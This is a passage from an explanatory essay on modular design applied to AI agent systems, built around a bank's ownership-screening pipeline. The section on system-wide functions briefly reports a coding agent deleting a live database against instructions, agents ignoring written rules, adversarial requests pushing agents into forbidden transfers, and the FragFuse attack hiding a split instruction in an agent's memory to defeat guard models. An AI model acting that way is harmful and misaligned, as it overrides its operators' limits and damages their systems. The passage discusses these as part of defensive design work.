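| Sort gradually or on demand, not all at once | Alphabetizing, output | Alphabetizer |

If all five changes happened, programmers would have to reopen modules 16 times under the division by step and five times under the alternative.

Parnas proposed starting with a list of the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, then designing each module to hide one of them from the other modules. He called this information hiding. He thought starting from a flowchart was almost always a mistake, because a decision such as how to store a line affects nearly every step. He also found an error in his own design. He had specified the order in which the shifter lists the shifts, although no other module needed to know it. That ruled out a program that produces the shifts already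 in alphabetical order.

Hiding decisions can make a program slower. In the alternative design, the program may have to call a function every time it reads a character, and sorting a long list requires many reads. Parnas's remedy was a tool that copies a function's code into the places that use it, so that programmers still work with separate modules but the running program may no longer contain the boundaries between them. Compilers now do much of this automatically. Nothing comparable exists for two AI agents, which use tokens and time on each message between them, so Parnas's caveat about speed matters more for AI systems than for ordinary software.

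The example is more an argument than a test, because Parnas chose the five changes himself. He also described his view that the alternative is easier to understand as subjective. The criterion depends on a forecast, and if the changes that come are not the ones on the list, the modules hide the wrong things. He did have some other evidence from his group, which had divided a translator for a programming notation in the same way. They found that the division suited both a compiler and several kinds of interpreter, with many routines needing only slight changes.

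The bank's components follow the steps of the work, and no single component handles the spelling of foreign names. Under Parnas's criterion, the bank should put that decision in its own module, because a different spelling can change the screening result.

### The design structure matrix

The index program is small enough for one person to see all its dependencies. For larger systems, engineers have used the design structure matrix since about 1980. It is a square table that lists the system's parts in the same order down the side and across the top.

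The designer first lists the parts. The bank's system has six if the language model's instructions count separately, which makes sense because the bank writes the instructions and another company makes the model. The designer then marks the dependencies. A mark means that the part in that row may have to change when the part in that column does.

The instructions depend on the language model, because wording that suits one model may not suit the next. They also depend on the document search, whose papers they describe, and on the deciding component, whose rules work only with a certain kind of summary. The screening tool's settings depend on the model and the instructions, which together determine how names are spelled. The deciding component depends on the instructions for the form of the summary and on the screening tool for the meaning of the scores. The human reviewer's checklist depends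 on the deciding component, which assembles the file. With the parts in alphabetical order, the matrix looks like this.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 Deciding component | – | | × | | | × |
| 2 Document search | | – | | | | |
| 3 Instructions | × | × | – | × | | |
| 4 Language model | | | | – | | |
| 5 Reviewer | × | | | | – | |
| 6 Screening tool | | | × | × | | – |

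The designer then reorders the parts so that, as far as possible, each comes after the parts it depends on. For large systems, software does the reordering.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 Document search | – | | | | | |
| 2 Language model | | – | | | | |
| 3 Instructions | × | × | – | | × | |
| 4 Screening tool | | × | × | – | | |
| 5 Deciding component | | | × | × | – | |
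| 6 Reviewer | | | | | × | – |

If all the marks could be moved below the diagonal, the parts would form a hierarchy, in which each depends only on parts above it in the table. Parnas valued this property because it lets people reuse the parts that others depend on to build something new. His line storage module, for example, could have become the basis of a question-answering system. But he regarded hierarchy as separate from information hiding, since a system can have a hierarchy and still expose all its important decisions.

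Here one mark stays above the diagonal however the parts are ordered. The instructions depend on the deciding component, which depends on the screening tool, which depends on the instructions. The designer clusters these three parts because the effects of a change to any of them may pass around the loop and require another change to the same part. One person can take charge of all three, or the designer can break the loop with a design rule.

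Suppose the bank creates a standard customer record with fixed fields for owners and directors and one agreed way of spelling names. A short conventional program converts each name to that spelling. The instructions must now produce the record, regardless of how the deciding component uses it. The screening tool depends only on the record, and the deciding component depends on the record and the screening scores. This removes the loop, but four parts now rely on the record, so the bank should standardize only what it expects to leave unchanged for a long time.

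### Propagation cost

Propagation cost is the share of a system that a change to an average part could reach, directly or indirectly. To calculate it, the analyst first adds the indirect dependencies to the matrix. If A depends on B and B depends on C, then A gets a mark for C, and the analyst repeats this until no new marks appear. Each part also counts as depending on itself. For *n* parts, with *D* as the matrix of direct dependencies and *I* as the matrix with marks only on the diagonal,

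*V* = *I* + *D* + *D*² + … + *D*^(*n*−1), and propagation cost = (number of marked cells in *V*) / *n*².

*D*² marks the pairs of parts connected by a chain of two links, *D*³ marks those connected by a chain of three, and so on. A cell counts once, however many chains connect its two parts. If a chain connects two different parts, then a chain of at most *n* − 1 links does too.

The table shows how many of the bank's six parts a change to each part could reach, including the part itself. The last column gives the counts for a case in which the designer has overlooked one dependency. In that case, the screening tool still depends on the instructions, because they tell the model to leave out middle names and the conversion program can't restore them.

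| Part that changes | No fixed record | Fixed record | Fixed record, one dependency overlooked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Document search | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Language model | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Instructions | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Screening tool | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Deciding component | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Reviewer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total, out of 36 | 23 | 11 | 20 |
| Propagation cost | 64% | 31% | 56% |

The record cuts the propagation cost from 64 to 31 per cent, or to 33 per cent if the record itself is counted as a seventh part. A change to the record would reach five of the seven parts. But the single overlooked dependency undoes most of the improvement, and a designer who had missed it would still report 31 per cent. The measure also treats every link as equally strong, so a dependency that matters once a year counts as much as one that matters every day.

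### What the measures showed in real software

Programs are easy to study this way because a tool can read the source code and record which files use which others. *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, 2006) compared the Linux operating system, which volunteers developed in the open, with the Mozilla web browser, which began as a company's product. The first version of Mozilla was significantly less modular than Linux. Mozilla's developers then redesigned it to be more modular, and the new version was more modular than Linux.

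The researchers called these results exploratory. A comparison of two products can't separate the effect of the organisation from the difference between a browser and an operating system. The before-and-after comparison of Mozilla is more informative, because it shows that managers can change a product's structure on purpose. A separate question is whether a product's structure tends to match that of the organisation that builds it, which researchers call mirroring.

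Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak (2014), in *Hidden Structure*, showed why designers can't simply trust a program's folder structure. They compared an early version of Mozilla with a large commercial program. With the files in folder order, the two programs' dependency matrices looked much alike, and their scores on a standard measure of coupling were similar, at 5.39 and 4.86. Reordering the files revealed that a third of those in Mozilla formed a single loop, in which each file depended on all the others. That loop, the files that depended on it and the files it depended on made up 73 per cent of the program.

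They repeated the analysis on a non-random sample of 1,286 releases of 17 applications and found a dominant loop of this kind in most of them. The loop's files were often scattered across many folders, so an architect looking at the folders could easily miss it. Its size varied widely even among programs with the same function, and open, distributed organisations tended to have smaller loops.

A student exercise shows in more detail what creates such links. *Decoupling Level* (Mo, Cai and colleagues, 2016) analyses three solutions to the same ten-week assignment, a program for making and grading questionnaires. In the best solution, the survey component used only a general description of a question, so a student could change how multiple-choice questions worked without touching the survey. In the worst, the equivalent component depended on every type of question and answer, and only two components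 could change independently. Propagation cost was 25 per cent in the best solution, 37 per cent in the middle one and 51 per cent in the worst.

However, propagation cost tends to fall as a program grows, whether or not the design is better. Among the open-source projects that Mo and colleagues measured, 70 per cent of those with more than 1,000 files had a propagation cost below 20 per cent, compared with about 48 per cent of the smaller ones. They proposed a different measure, the decoupling level, which is higher for programs made of small modules that people can replace without affecting the rest. A hundred files score 100 per cent when divided into 25 independent modules, but 35 per cent when they form a single module. Across 129 projects, changes and bug fixes were more localised in those with higher decoupling levels.

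Sturtevant's MIT thesis, *System design and the cost of architectural complexity* (2013), examined eight versions of one firm's product. Differences in architectural complexity could account for a 50 per cent drop in productivity, a threefold increase in defect density and a tenfold increase in staff turnover. These effects are large, but they come from a single company, and the statistical analysis may not show that complexity caused them. A firm may, for example, assign its hardest and most urgent work to the parts of a program that are already complex.

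Cai, He and colleagues studied 1,252 projects at Google in *Understanding Architectural Complexity, Maintenance Burden, and Developer Sentiment*. They measured how much of each project's new and edited code went into features and how much into fixing bugs, and found that projects with higher propagation cost devoted a larger share to bugs. Developers who did more feature work were also less likely to report in surveys that complicated code was slowing them down. The study could use only the changes that Google's records labelled as feature or bug work, a little under half of the total. It also didn't follow projects over time, and a finished product with many users gets more bug reports and fewer new features than a young one, even if its code is well organised.

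### Dependencies that nobody declared

A tool that maps source code finds a dependency when one file refers to another by name. The bank's instructions might not mention the language model an employee tuned them for, and the screening tool's settings do not refer to how that model spells names. An automatic map of the bank's code would therefore miss some of the most important dependencies.

Instructions can also conflict with one another. In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) examined the standing instructions, or system prompts, of three AI coding agents as they were in February 2026. Mason divided the 1,490-line prompt for Anthropic's Claude Code into 56 blocks, compared those that covered the same subject, and identified 21 places where they interfered with each other.

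Four of the 21 problems were outright contradictions. One section required the agent to use a to-do list tool all the time, while the sections on submitting code banned it. In 13 cases, two or three sections repeated the same rule in slightly different words. Such a rule is a design decision without a module of its own, so an editor who changes one copy has to remember the others. In another case, one section restricted the file-editing tools while the agent was planning, and a general policy kept it from using the command line for file work instead, but neither section mentioned the other. A simple program could have found 20 of the 21 problems by comparing the subject and wording of the blocks.

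Google's developers assembled the prompt for Gemini CLI from separate modules but left gaps between them. A user could save a preference for the agent to remember. When the conversation became too long, another set of instructions had the model summarise it in a fixed format. That format had no field for saved preferences, so Mason concluded that the agent would lose them. Each module did its own job correctly, but nobody had specified what the summary must preserve. Google fixed a related fault in January 2026 but did not add the missing field.

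Mason analysed only the text, without running the agents, so some of the contradictions may have had little effect on what the agents did. One person labelled all 21 problems, without a second opinion. A series of language models also read the prompts and produced another 152 findings, but there is no record that a person checked each one. An October 2026 revision withdrew an earlier claim that the models had confirmed one another's findings, because each had been told not to repeat earlier findings. The study's suggestion that long single prompts and modular prompts fail in different ways rests on one example of each.

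Developers often try to tell coding agents where the boundaries are, using files that the agents load at the start of each session. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, compared 3,602 of these files, from 3,346 open-source projects, with the code. The files were accurate about where things were. Ghimire and Damian estimated that only 2.2 per cent of the 41,090 mentions of folders and files they checked were wrong.

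The files were less reliable about dependencies. The study tested 184 rules, such as a ban on using one part of a program from within another, and confirmed that the code already broke 33 of them on the day they were written. Nearly all of those remained broken. For 26 of them, all the offending code was older than the project's first such file. One project's file banned a library from business code that used it in 107 places. Often the developers were describing the structure they wanted, such as one without an old library they were phasing out, but most did not write that it was a goal. An agent then sees a rule in its instructions and many violations of it in the code.

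The true share of broken rules is probably higher than 18 per cent, because the checker missed a violation in five of 40 rules that it had passed. About half of the rules the researchers found were too vague to test. Agents were seldom responsible for the violations. After developers wrote the rules, only 14 of 7,480 later changes to the relevant code clearly broke one. Changes that an agent had helped with broke rules about 1.8 times as often as the rest, but 14 cases are too few to tell whether the difference is real. The study did not test whether agents follow the rule or the code when the two disagree.

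The bank can therefore start its matrix from a written description of its system, but it should check each mark. It can search its records for pairs of parts that employees repeatedly change together even though neither refers to the other. It can also change one part at a time, rerun the same applications, and mark every part whose results change. This test would reveal the middle-names problem, but only if it included enough applicants whose middle names matter.

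### Dividing a trained model

The bank might like to replace only the part of the language model that spells names, but nobody designed such a part. Training adjusts all the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) together, so any modules inside it would have to form on their own.

There is some evidence that people can split small networks into modules. Pan and Rajan, in *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules* (2020), took networks that sort small pictures into categories, such as handwritten digits, and extracted one module for each category. They could reuse these modules in other networks, or swap one for another, without retraining and with about the same accuracy. The categories made it obvious where to divide these networks. But a language model has no such list of outputs, and the bank's model uses its knowledge of Russian spelling in many tasks.

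Other work suggests that a network's natural divisions don't match the ones an engineer would choose. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2021), Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber searched for the weights that a network needs for a particular function. They found that ordinary networks often learn the same function again elsewhere instead of reusing it. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found nearly the opposite in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023). In a version of GPT-2, about 78 per cent of the attention heads (components that move information between words) behind one language task also served a different one. An engineer who replaced a part could therefore miss a duplicate or damage an unrelated ability.

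Finding where a model seems to store a fact is not enough to make that fact replaceable either. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues compared the layers where a standard test located a fact with the layers where editing the weights changed that fact most successfully. They found that the test's results were almost no help in predicting which layers to edit.

These experiments used models far smaller than those now in commercial use, and a failure to find clean modules doesn't prove that there are none. Still, system designers shouldn't assume that a supplier can change one ability of a model and leave the others alone. In the bank's matrix, the whole model is one part. Developers can also add an adapter to a finished model. An adapter is a small, removable set of extra weights trained for a particular job. It generally works only with the model it was trained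 for, so it would need its own row in the matrix, with a mark in the model's column.

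## Deciding which module does what

Even when the boundaries between parts are clean, someone must decide which part does each job. The bank, for example, needs one spelling for each foreign name, which could come from the language model's instructions, a separate conversion program or the screening tool's settings. Engineers call this choice the allocation of functions, and much of their vocabulary for it comes from a 1995 paper about manufactured goods.

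### One function per part, or several

*The role of product architecture in the manufacturing firm* (Ulrich, 1995) defines a product's architecture as the arrangement of its functions, the mapping from functions to physical parts, and the specification of the interfaces between interacting parts. Its main example is a trailer with six functions: connecting to the vehicle, protecting the cargo from weather, reducing air drag, supporting the load, suspending the trailer, and transferring the load to the road.

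In the modular trailer, each function has its own part: a hitch, a box, a fairing that smooths the airflow, a bed, springs and wheels. In the integral trailer, most parts share functions. Its body has an upper and a lower half, and the strips of metal between slots act as springs. The cargo hangs by straps from the upper half, which also keeps out the rain.

A modular design needs decoupled interfaces as well as one function per part. If a trailer's box grips the bed through a slot exactly as tall as the bed is thick, a buyer who needs a thicker bed also needs a new box.

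Ulrich compared what it would take to sell every version of a trailer that customers might want. They choose one of two hitches, decide whether to have drag reduction, and pick one of three levels each of weather protection, load and ride quality. That makes 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 trailers.

| Modular trailer | Kinds needed | Integral trailer | Kinds needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fairing | 1 | Upper half | 27 |
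| Hitch | 2 | Lower half | 27 |
| Box | 3 | Nose piece | 12 |
| Bed | 3 | Straps | 3 |
| Springs | 3 | Slot covers | 3 |
| Wheels | 1 | Wheels | 1 |
| Total | 13 | Total | 73 |

Ulrich gives the modular total as 12, but the parts he lists add up to 13. The options add up across parts in the modular design but multiply within a part in the integral design. The integral nose piece helps with the hitch, the drag and the load, so it needs 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 versions. The difference matters less if a factory has computer-controlled rollers and laser cutters that can make any version to order, because the firm then doesn't need special tooling or a large stock for each of the 73 kinds of part.

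Modular products are also easier to change. A firm that wants a softer ride fits new springs to the modular trailer, but has to redesign both halves of the integral one.

Either a modular or an integral design can perform better, depending on the characteristic. Ulrich calls a characteristic local if it depends on one region of the product, as the brightness of a tail light does. Engineers can concentrate on improving a separate lamp, or buy one that a specialist has refined for years. A global characteristic, such as weight, depends on nearly every part, and Ulrich argues that designers can optimise it only with an integral design. Some high-performance motorcycles have no separate frame because the casing of the engine and gearbox is strong enough to do the frame's job. He reasons from examples and offers no measurements. He also thinks that in most cases the simpler management of a modular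 project far outweighs the lost performance.

Response time and cost are global characteristics of an AI system. An agent that reads the ownership papers and judges their importance in one pass is an example of function sharing, like the motorcycle casing. If the bank gives the two jobs to separate agents, it may pay to have the same pages read twice.

Ulrich divides modular designs into three types by how the parts connect. In a slot design every connection is different, so a car radio can't go where the speedometer goes. In a bus design all the parts attach to one common part in the same way, like expansion cards in a computer. In a sectional design the parts attach directly to one another through identical connections, like pipes. The bank's current system is a slot design because each component exchanges a different kind of data with the deciding component. The standard customer record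 would bring it closer to a bus design.

### Modular function deployment

Ulrich ends with a list of questions for designers and says that no fixed procedure yields the best architecture. Gunnar Erixon proposed a more structured procedure in his 1998 Stockholm doctoral thesis, *Modular function deployment*. The bank could use its five steps as follows.

**Clarifying what customers need.** The customers here are the bank's staff and its regulator, who want few missed matches, few false alarms, quick answers and decisions they can trace to a document. The designer turns each of these needs into a measure, such as missed matches per thousand test files.

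**Choose a technical solution for each function.** The bank keeps the solutions it already has and adds the name-conversion program.

To group the solutions into modules, the designer compares each one with twelve "module drivers", or reasons for a company to make something a separate module. *A Systematic Qualitative Comparison of Five Approaches to Modularity* (Borjesson, 2010) lists them. They include using a part in many variants, carrying it over to later generations, planning to change it, testing it separately and having a supplier for it. Recycling and styling are also on the list but hardly matter to the bank. The table marks the drivers that matter to the bank.

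| Solution | A supplier sells it | The technology changes fast | The bank plans to change it | Separate tests are possible | Other departments need it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Document search | × | | | × | × |
| Language model | × | × | | | |
| Instructions | | × | × | | |
| Name conversion | | | | × | × |
| List comparison | × | | | × | × |
| Screening threshold | | | × | | |
| Acceptance rules | | | × | | |

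The threshold and the acceptance rules have the same profile, because both reflect how much risk the bank will accept, so they belong together in the deciding component. Name conversion should be its own module because the payments department also screens names. The document search and the list comparison share a profile too, but the designer keeps them apart because they affect separate measures from the first step: the search affects how complete the file is, and the comparison affects how many matches the bank misses.

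The designer evaluates the proposed modules by estimating the benefits and drawbacks of each. The drivers are reasons to separate the instructions from the model, but the bank's design structure matrix shows that the two are linked, so one person should be in charge of both.

**Improve each module.** Engineers then refine the modules one at a time.

Borjesson scored the procedure and four other methods against twelve criteria. Modular function deployment stood out for recording customer requirements and business strategy, while only the design structure matrix received full marks for repeatability. The scores are Borjesson's own judgement, based on experience.

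A weakness of the procedure is that designers consider how to put the parts together only in the last step, when the boundaries are already fixed. In *Establishing assembly-oriented modular product architectures through Design for Assembly*, Monetti, Lundström and colleagues (2025) considered assembly earlier and redesigned a leaf blower this way. By their own metrics, the new design took less effort to assemble. They didn't test the method in industry, and some of them work for Modular Management, a consultancy that specialises in it. In an AI system, the counterpart to assembly effort is the overhead of messages between components, which the bank should estimate while it is still grouping the solutions.

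### Functions that belong to the whole system

Some functions can't be assigned to a single component. For example, the bank must keep applicants' papers from people who have no right to them, record what each component did, protect personal data, and refuse to act in certain cases. If one component ignores one of these rules, the rule fails for the whole system. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) treats safety, privacy and auditability as dimensions that cut across everything an agent does, from perception to audit.

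Permission for one step of a task doesn't imply permission for the next. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that prepares a report from approved records, has another agent review it and sends it to a named person. The assistant needs separate permissions to read the records, send them to an outside processing service, share the draft with the reviewing agent and deliver the report. Likewise, the bank's document search may be allowed to open a director's passport scan even though nobody has authorised the bank to send that scan to the language model's supplier.

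The bank can repeat such rules in every component, put them in one module, or enforce them in the surrounding software.

Repetition is the easiest option, since it only means adding a sentence to each component's instructions. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and gives the example of a coding agent that deleted a company's live database despite clear instructions to change nothing. Tests also suggest that agents do not reliably follow instructions. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) reports that Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 complied with 78 per cent of rules written as direct instructions and 64 per cent of those with conditional wording. For the model Qwen3-Coder-Next, compliance was below 1.5 per cent whatever the wording.

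The same text can even have opposite effects on different models. *SOCpilot* (2026) tested the same policy on two models handling 200 security incidents. Violations fell slightly with GPT-5.2 and rose sharply with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A component may also lack the facts it needs to apply a rule. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) added an organisation's rules to the instructions but withheld facts about the people and files involved. Violations in risky cases fell from 286 in 300 to 122 in 300, which is a large improvement but would be a poor result for a privacy rule.

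A single module is easier to update and audit. *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* (2025) argues for a dedicated component because outsiders can manipulate the model doing the main task. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with requests designed to make an agent break a rule, such as a limit on transfer size. The table gives the results for new scenarios similar to those in the training data.

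| Set-up | Episodes in which a forbidden action went through | Harmless episodes refused or blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent without the policy | 98.5% | 0% |
| Agent with the policy in its instructions | 14.8% | 8.8% |
| Separate guard model, after training on such cases | 8.2% | 7.5% |

Of eight other guard set-ups without such training, six let through more forbidden actions than the instructions did. A separate module therefore helps only if it works well. The comparison isn't quite even, since the guards checked a fixed set of proposed actions, while the agent with the policy could revise its actions. A guard based on a language model can also be manipulated. Baracaldo describes an attack called FragFuse, which defeated three such guards by splitting a forbidden instruction among harmless text in an agent's long-term memory.

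The third option is to enforce the rules in ordinary software around the components. In the traditional design that Baracaldo recommends, a checkpoint intercepts each action, a decision service looks up the stored policy, and the checkpoint allows or blocks the action. Programmers can change the policy without touching the components. In *SOCpilot*, enforcement by fixed code reduced risk without reducing how much of the task the models covered. Enforcement inside the operating system can catch more violations, because it applies to any change to a file, whichever command caused it. *ActPlane* (2026) reports that a system of this kind detected 77 per cent of violations, compared with 34 to 40 per cent for a language-model filter and two kinds of check on tool calls.

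Fixed code can enforce only rules that programmers can define exactly. It can block a transfer above 10,000 euros, but it can't reliably recognise flattery or a suspicious business story. The bank would therefore do best to keep each rule in one place and apply it wherever it is relevant.

| Function | Where the bank keeps the rule | Where the rule takes effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access control | One policy file | Every tool and data store, before it answers a request |
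| Logging | One log format | The software that carries messages between components |
| Privacy | One list of protected fields | The gateway through which text leaves for the model's supplier |
| Refusal under a fixed rule | The deciding component | The account system, which opens no account without a signature |
| Refusal that takes judgement | The model's instructions and the reviewer's checklist | The model and the reviewer |

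### Dividing the work between people and machines

The bank must also decide which functions to give its human reviewer. In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues addressed this question in a report on air traffic control. They listed what people did better than the machines of the time: noticing faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long ago, reasoning from particular cases and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, calculating, doing many things at once, and storing information briefly and then erasing it completely. A designer could then give each function to whichever was better at it.

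Parts of the list are out of date, since computers now recognise faces and search millions of documents. A deeper objection is that a designer can't move a function from a person to a machine and leave the rest of the work as it was. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating the easy parts of a job leaves the operator with the hard parts and less practice at them. The operator also has to watch a machine that rarely fails, which people do badly. Sidney Dekker and David Woods argued in 2002 that automation creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often ones nobody anticipated.

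Before the bank automated its check, a clerk read all of a company's ownership papers and knew the company fairly well by the time she signed. The reviewer now reads a one-page summary. He can handle many more files, but he doesn't know each company well enough to notice when a director is missing.

He can catch an error only if the file contains some sign of it. Suppose that 20 of the 2,000 files he signs each year contain an error. In eight of them, the file contradicts itself. For instance, the summary omits a director who is named on the attached registration form. In the other 12, the document search missed the relevant paper, or a name scored just below the threshold and the file doesn't show the score. If he notices three in four of the visible errors, he catches six of the 20. If he read every file with perfect attention, he would catch eight, or one in every 250 files.

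The bank gains more by changing what he can see. If four of the hidden errors are near misses, a list of names that scored just below the threshold would make 12 errors visible, and he would catch nine at the same level of attention. He is also useful for flagged matches, where a birth date or photograph may show that the customer is a different person with the same name. But the bank can't expect him to notice that a new model has started spelling names differently, because no single file would reveal it.

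### Separating drafting, checking and deciding

Several AI designs assign reviewing to separate agents. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes one that writes documents from source material. A Composer agent drafts the text, a Corroborator compares each claim with the sources, and a Critic scores the draft from 0 to 100 without access to the sources. A draft that fails either check goes back to the Composer with comments, and the process normally ends when the score reaches 85.

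The Critic can't open the sources because its software has no function for retrieving them. Waites argues that a reader who knows the evidence exists may forgive a draft that explains it badly. Human organisations use similar separations, such as blind peer review, but these depend on people following the rules. Models follow written rules unreliably, so removing the function is the safer way to keep the roles apart.

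Waites reports on 474 writing projects, of which 69 per cent finished successfully, at an average cost of $0.29. The Corroborator checked 733 documents and rejected 52 per cent because at least one claim lacked support. In 98 projects with complete records, the Critic's score rose by an average of 25 points between the first and last drafts.

In one project, Waites's system had to write a literature review from a page of search results that contained only titles, authors and snippets. The Composer first invented themes, and the Corroborator rejected them. The Composer's second attempt acknowledged the problem but offered nothing to check. Its third listed what the search page contained and scored 28. On its fourth, it refused to invent a review and proposed four alternatives, scoring 85. This version of the system had access to writing about institutional design, including the idea of honest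 refusal, which may have influenced the result. Waites mentions an earlier case in which an agent without that material also moved towards refusing.

None of this shows that separating the roles caused the improvement. Waites notes that the study didn't compare the system with a single agent doing all the jobs, or with separate agents told to ignore the sources but still able to open them. No panel of experts graded the documents either, so the 25-point rise reflects only the Critic's own judgment. Waites treats the nearly even split between accepted and rejected documents as evidence of real quality control, but a checker that accepted half the documents at random would produce a similar split. All the agents ran on models from one family, Claude 4.5. The system also wrote the paper about itself, under Waites's direction.

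The idea could still suit the bank. One component would write the summary, and another would check the same documents for owners that the summary missed. The bank should use a different model for the second component, since the same model might overlook the same owner twice. It should then compare this design with a single agent on old files with known answers, a comparison that Waites lacked.

### Building software from single-purpose concepts

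Daniel Jackson's MIT lecture slides, *modularity in software* (2026), apply the one-function-per-part idea to ordinary programs. Many programmers organise code around things, so a blogging site has a module for users, one for articles and one for comments. The user module then handles unrelated jobs (logging in, following people and receiving notifications), a fault Jackson calls conflation. The code for marking an article as a favourite is split between the user and article modules, which he calls fragmentation. The modules also call one another, so programmers can't easily change or reuse one without the others.

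Jackson would instead build the site from "concepts", each of which has one purpose and keeps its own data. The blog would have concepts for authenticating, posting, commenting, favouriting, notifying and following. Short rules called synchronisations connect the concepts, which never call one another. For example, one rule notifies a post's author when someone comments on the post.

The bank could have concepts for collecting papers, naming, screening and deciding, with a rule that the screening concept checks each new owner's name when the naming concept records it. An auditor could read the rule without opening either module. The screening scores would still depend on spelling, though, because a synchronisation controls when the concepts act and can't guarantee that the threshold still suits the names. Jackson lists related remedies that programmers have tried before, including aspect-oriented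 programming (1997), in which they write a function such as logging once and a tool inserts it wherever the program needs it.

Jackson also warns against treating few dependencies and minimal interfaces as goals in themselves. To remove a direct link between a module for posts and a module for comments, programmers commonly add an intermediate module, called a factory, that creates comments for the post module. The post module then no longer mentions comments, but the code is much harder to read. Jackson would rather state the connection explicitly in the language of the problem, by saying that when a user deletes a post, the program deletes its comments too. He argues by example, and his slides include no measurements of how quickly programmers understand either version.

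The bank would run the same risk if the language model sent the deciding component only a single risk score. The interface would look very clean because almost nothing would pass through it. But neither the reviewer nor an auditor could tell from the score which owner had raised it, or whether the model had found all the owners.

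## Specifying the interfaces

An interface that gives the reviewer only a single risk score leaves out facts the reviewer needs. An interface can also specify so many details that nobody can improve one component without consulting the makers of all the others. Designers therefore have to choose which decisions the components share and which the makers of each component can settle alone.

### Design rules and hidden choices

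Design rules are decisions that designers fix early and show to everyone, and every module must obey them. The remaining decisions are hidden choices, which a module's makers can change without telling anybody. Baldwin recalls that she and Clark took the term "design rules" from Carver Mead and Lynn Conway, who wrote about chip design in 1980. Under good design rules, a module's makers need to know roughly what it should do, how it fits in and what counts as good performance, but not exactly how someone will later combine it with other modules.

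The classic case is IBM's System/360, a family of computers announced in 1964. IBM's earlier machines were largely incompatible, so customers who moved to a bigger one often had to rewrite their programs. IBM made the new family's processors "binary-compatible", meaning that a finished program would run on any of them without changes. The design rules covered whatever a program could rely on, such as the list of instructions and how the machine stored numbers, as well as the connection for devices such as disk and tape drives. The circuits were a hidden choice. The small Model 30 moved data eight bits at a time and the larger Model 65 moved 64 bits, but a payroll program gave the same results on both.

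Other firms soon plugged their own disk and tape drives into the connection IBM had designed for its own devices. The interface was too simple to patent, so IBM could only sue them afterwards. It won on most of the legal questions, but by then these firms were well established and customers expected open interfaces. According to Baldwin, 12 new subindustries emerged between 1965 and 1975. By 1980 more than 200 firms had entered the industry, and 80 per cent of them made modules rather than whole systems.

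Baldwin and Clark attributed this growth to the change in design. Baldwin now says they assumed, without much thought, that an industry's structure follows that of its products. Other conditions also changed. In 1969, for example, IBM announced that it would sell much of its software separately from its computers. The US government was suing it as a monopoly at the time.

In the bank's system, the standard customer record is a design rule. A decision, such as how to spell names, belongs in the design rules if two components can cause errors by making it differently. The order in which the model reads an applicant's papers can stay hidden inside its component.

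### Can a language model have a workable interface?

The Christensen Institute's *Definitions & Conditions for Modularity Theory* gives three conditions for two parties to work safely on either side of an interface. Both must know which of the component's attributes matter to the system (specifiability). They must be able to measure those attributes (verifiability). There must be no unpredictable interdependencies across the interface (predictability).

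System/360 met these conditions fairly well. IBM could write down what each instruction did, run the same program on two processors and compare the results. Programmers who followed the written rules could expect their programs to work on a model IBM had not built yet.

A language model meets the first condition only in part. Its supplier can specify how much text it accepts, what it costs and which output formats it supports. The bank has to work out which features of the content matter, and it might not learn that the spelling of surnames matters until the screening results change. Baldwin observes more generally that often only the people who do the work know its dependencies, and they may not be aware of what they know. Many companies wait for dependencies to show up as errors because tracing them costs too much.

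Checking a record's content takes more work than checking its form. A program can check that the record contains a date of birth, but someone has to open the registration papers to see whether the date is right. Detecting rare errors also takes very large tests. Suppose the bank wants to be 95 per cent confident that the model leaves out an owner in fewer than one file in 1,000. It needs about 3,000 test files with known answers and no omissions, since a model with an error rate of exactly one in 1,000 would still pass with probability 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. If the test reveals one omission, the bank needs about 4,700 files in total. It may have to repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the model.

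The third condition is the hardest to meet. Kang, Yang and Amin (2025), in *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance*, say that drift (unpredictable changes in a model's behaviour over time) and outputs that nobody can reproduce make such systems hard to verify. They would require every AI component to be replaceable and independently testable, with no hidden dependencies. Components would exchange only structured messages whose terms have an agreed meaning. The bank's language model, with its spelling habits, would fail this requirement.

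How well a model meets the conditions depends heavily on the job.

| Job for the model | Can the bank specify it? | Can it verify the result? | Can it predict the effects? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy the company's registration number | Yes | Yes, by looking it up in the official register | Yes, since the lookup catches most errors |
| Write a Russian surname in Latin letters | Yes, by naming a spelling standard | Yes, with a short program, if the papers show the original script | Only if the program enforces the standard |
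| List everyone who owns at least 25 per cent | Yes | Only by rereading the papers | Poorly, since long or badly scanned papers may cause omissions |
| Judge whether the company's account of its business is believable | Hardly | No, since experienced reviewers disagree | No |

The bank can therefore treat the model as a replaceable module for the first two jobs, but it has to design the instructions, the model and the reviewer's work together for the last one.

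### Interface contracts

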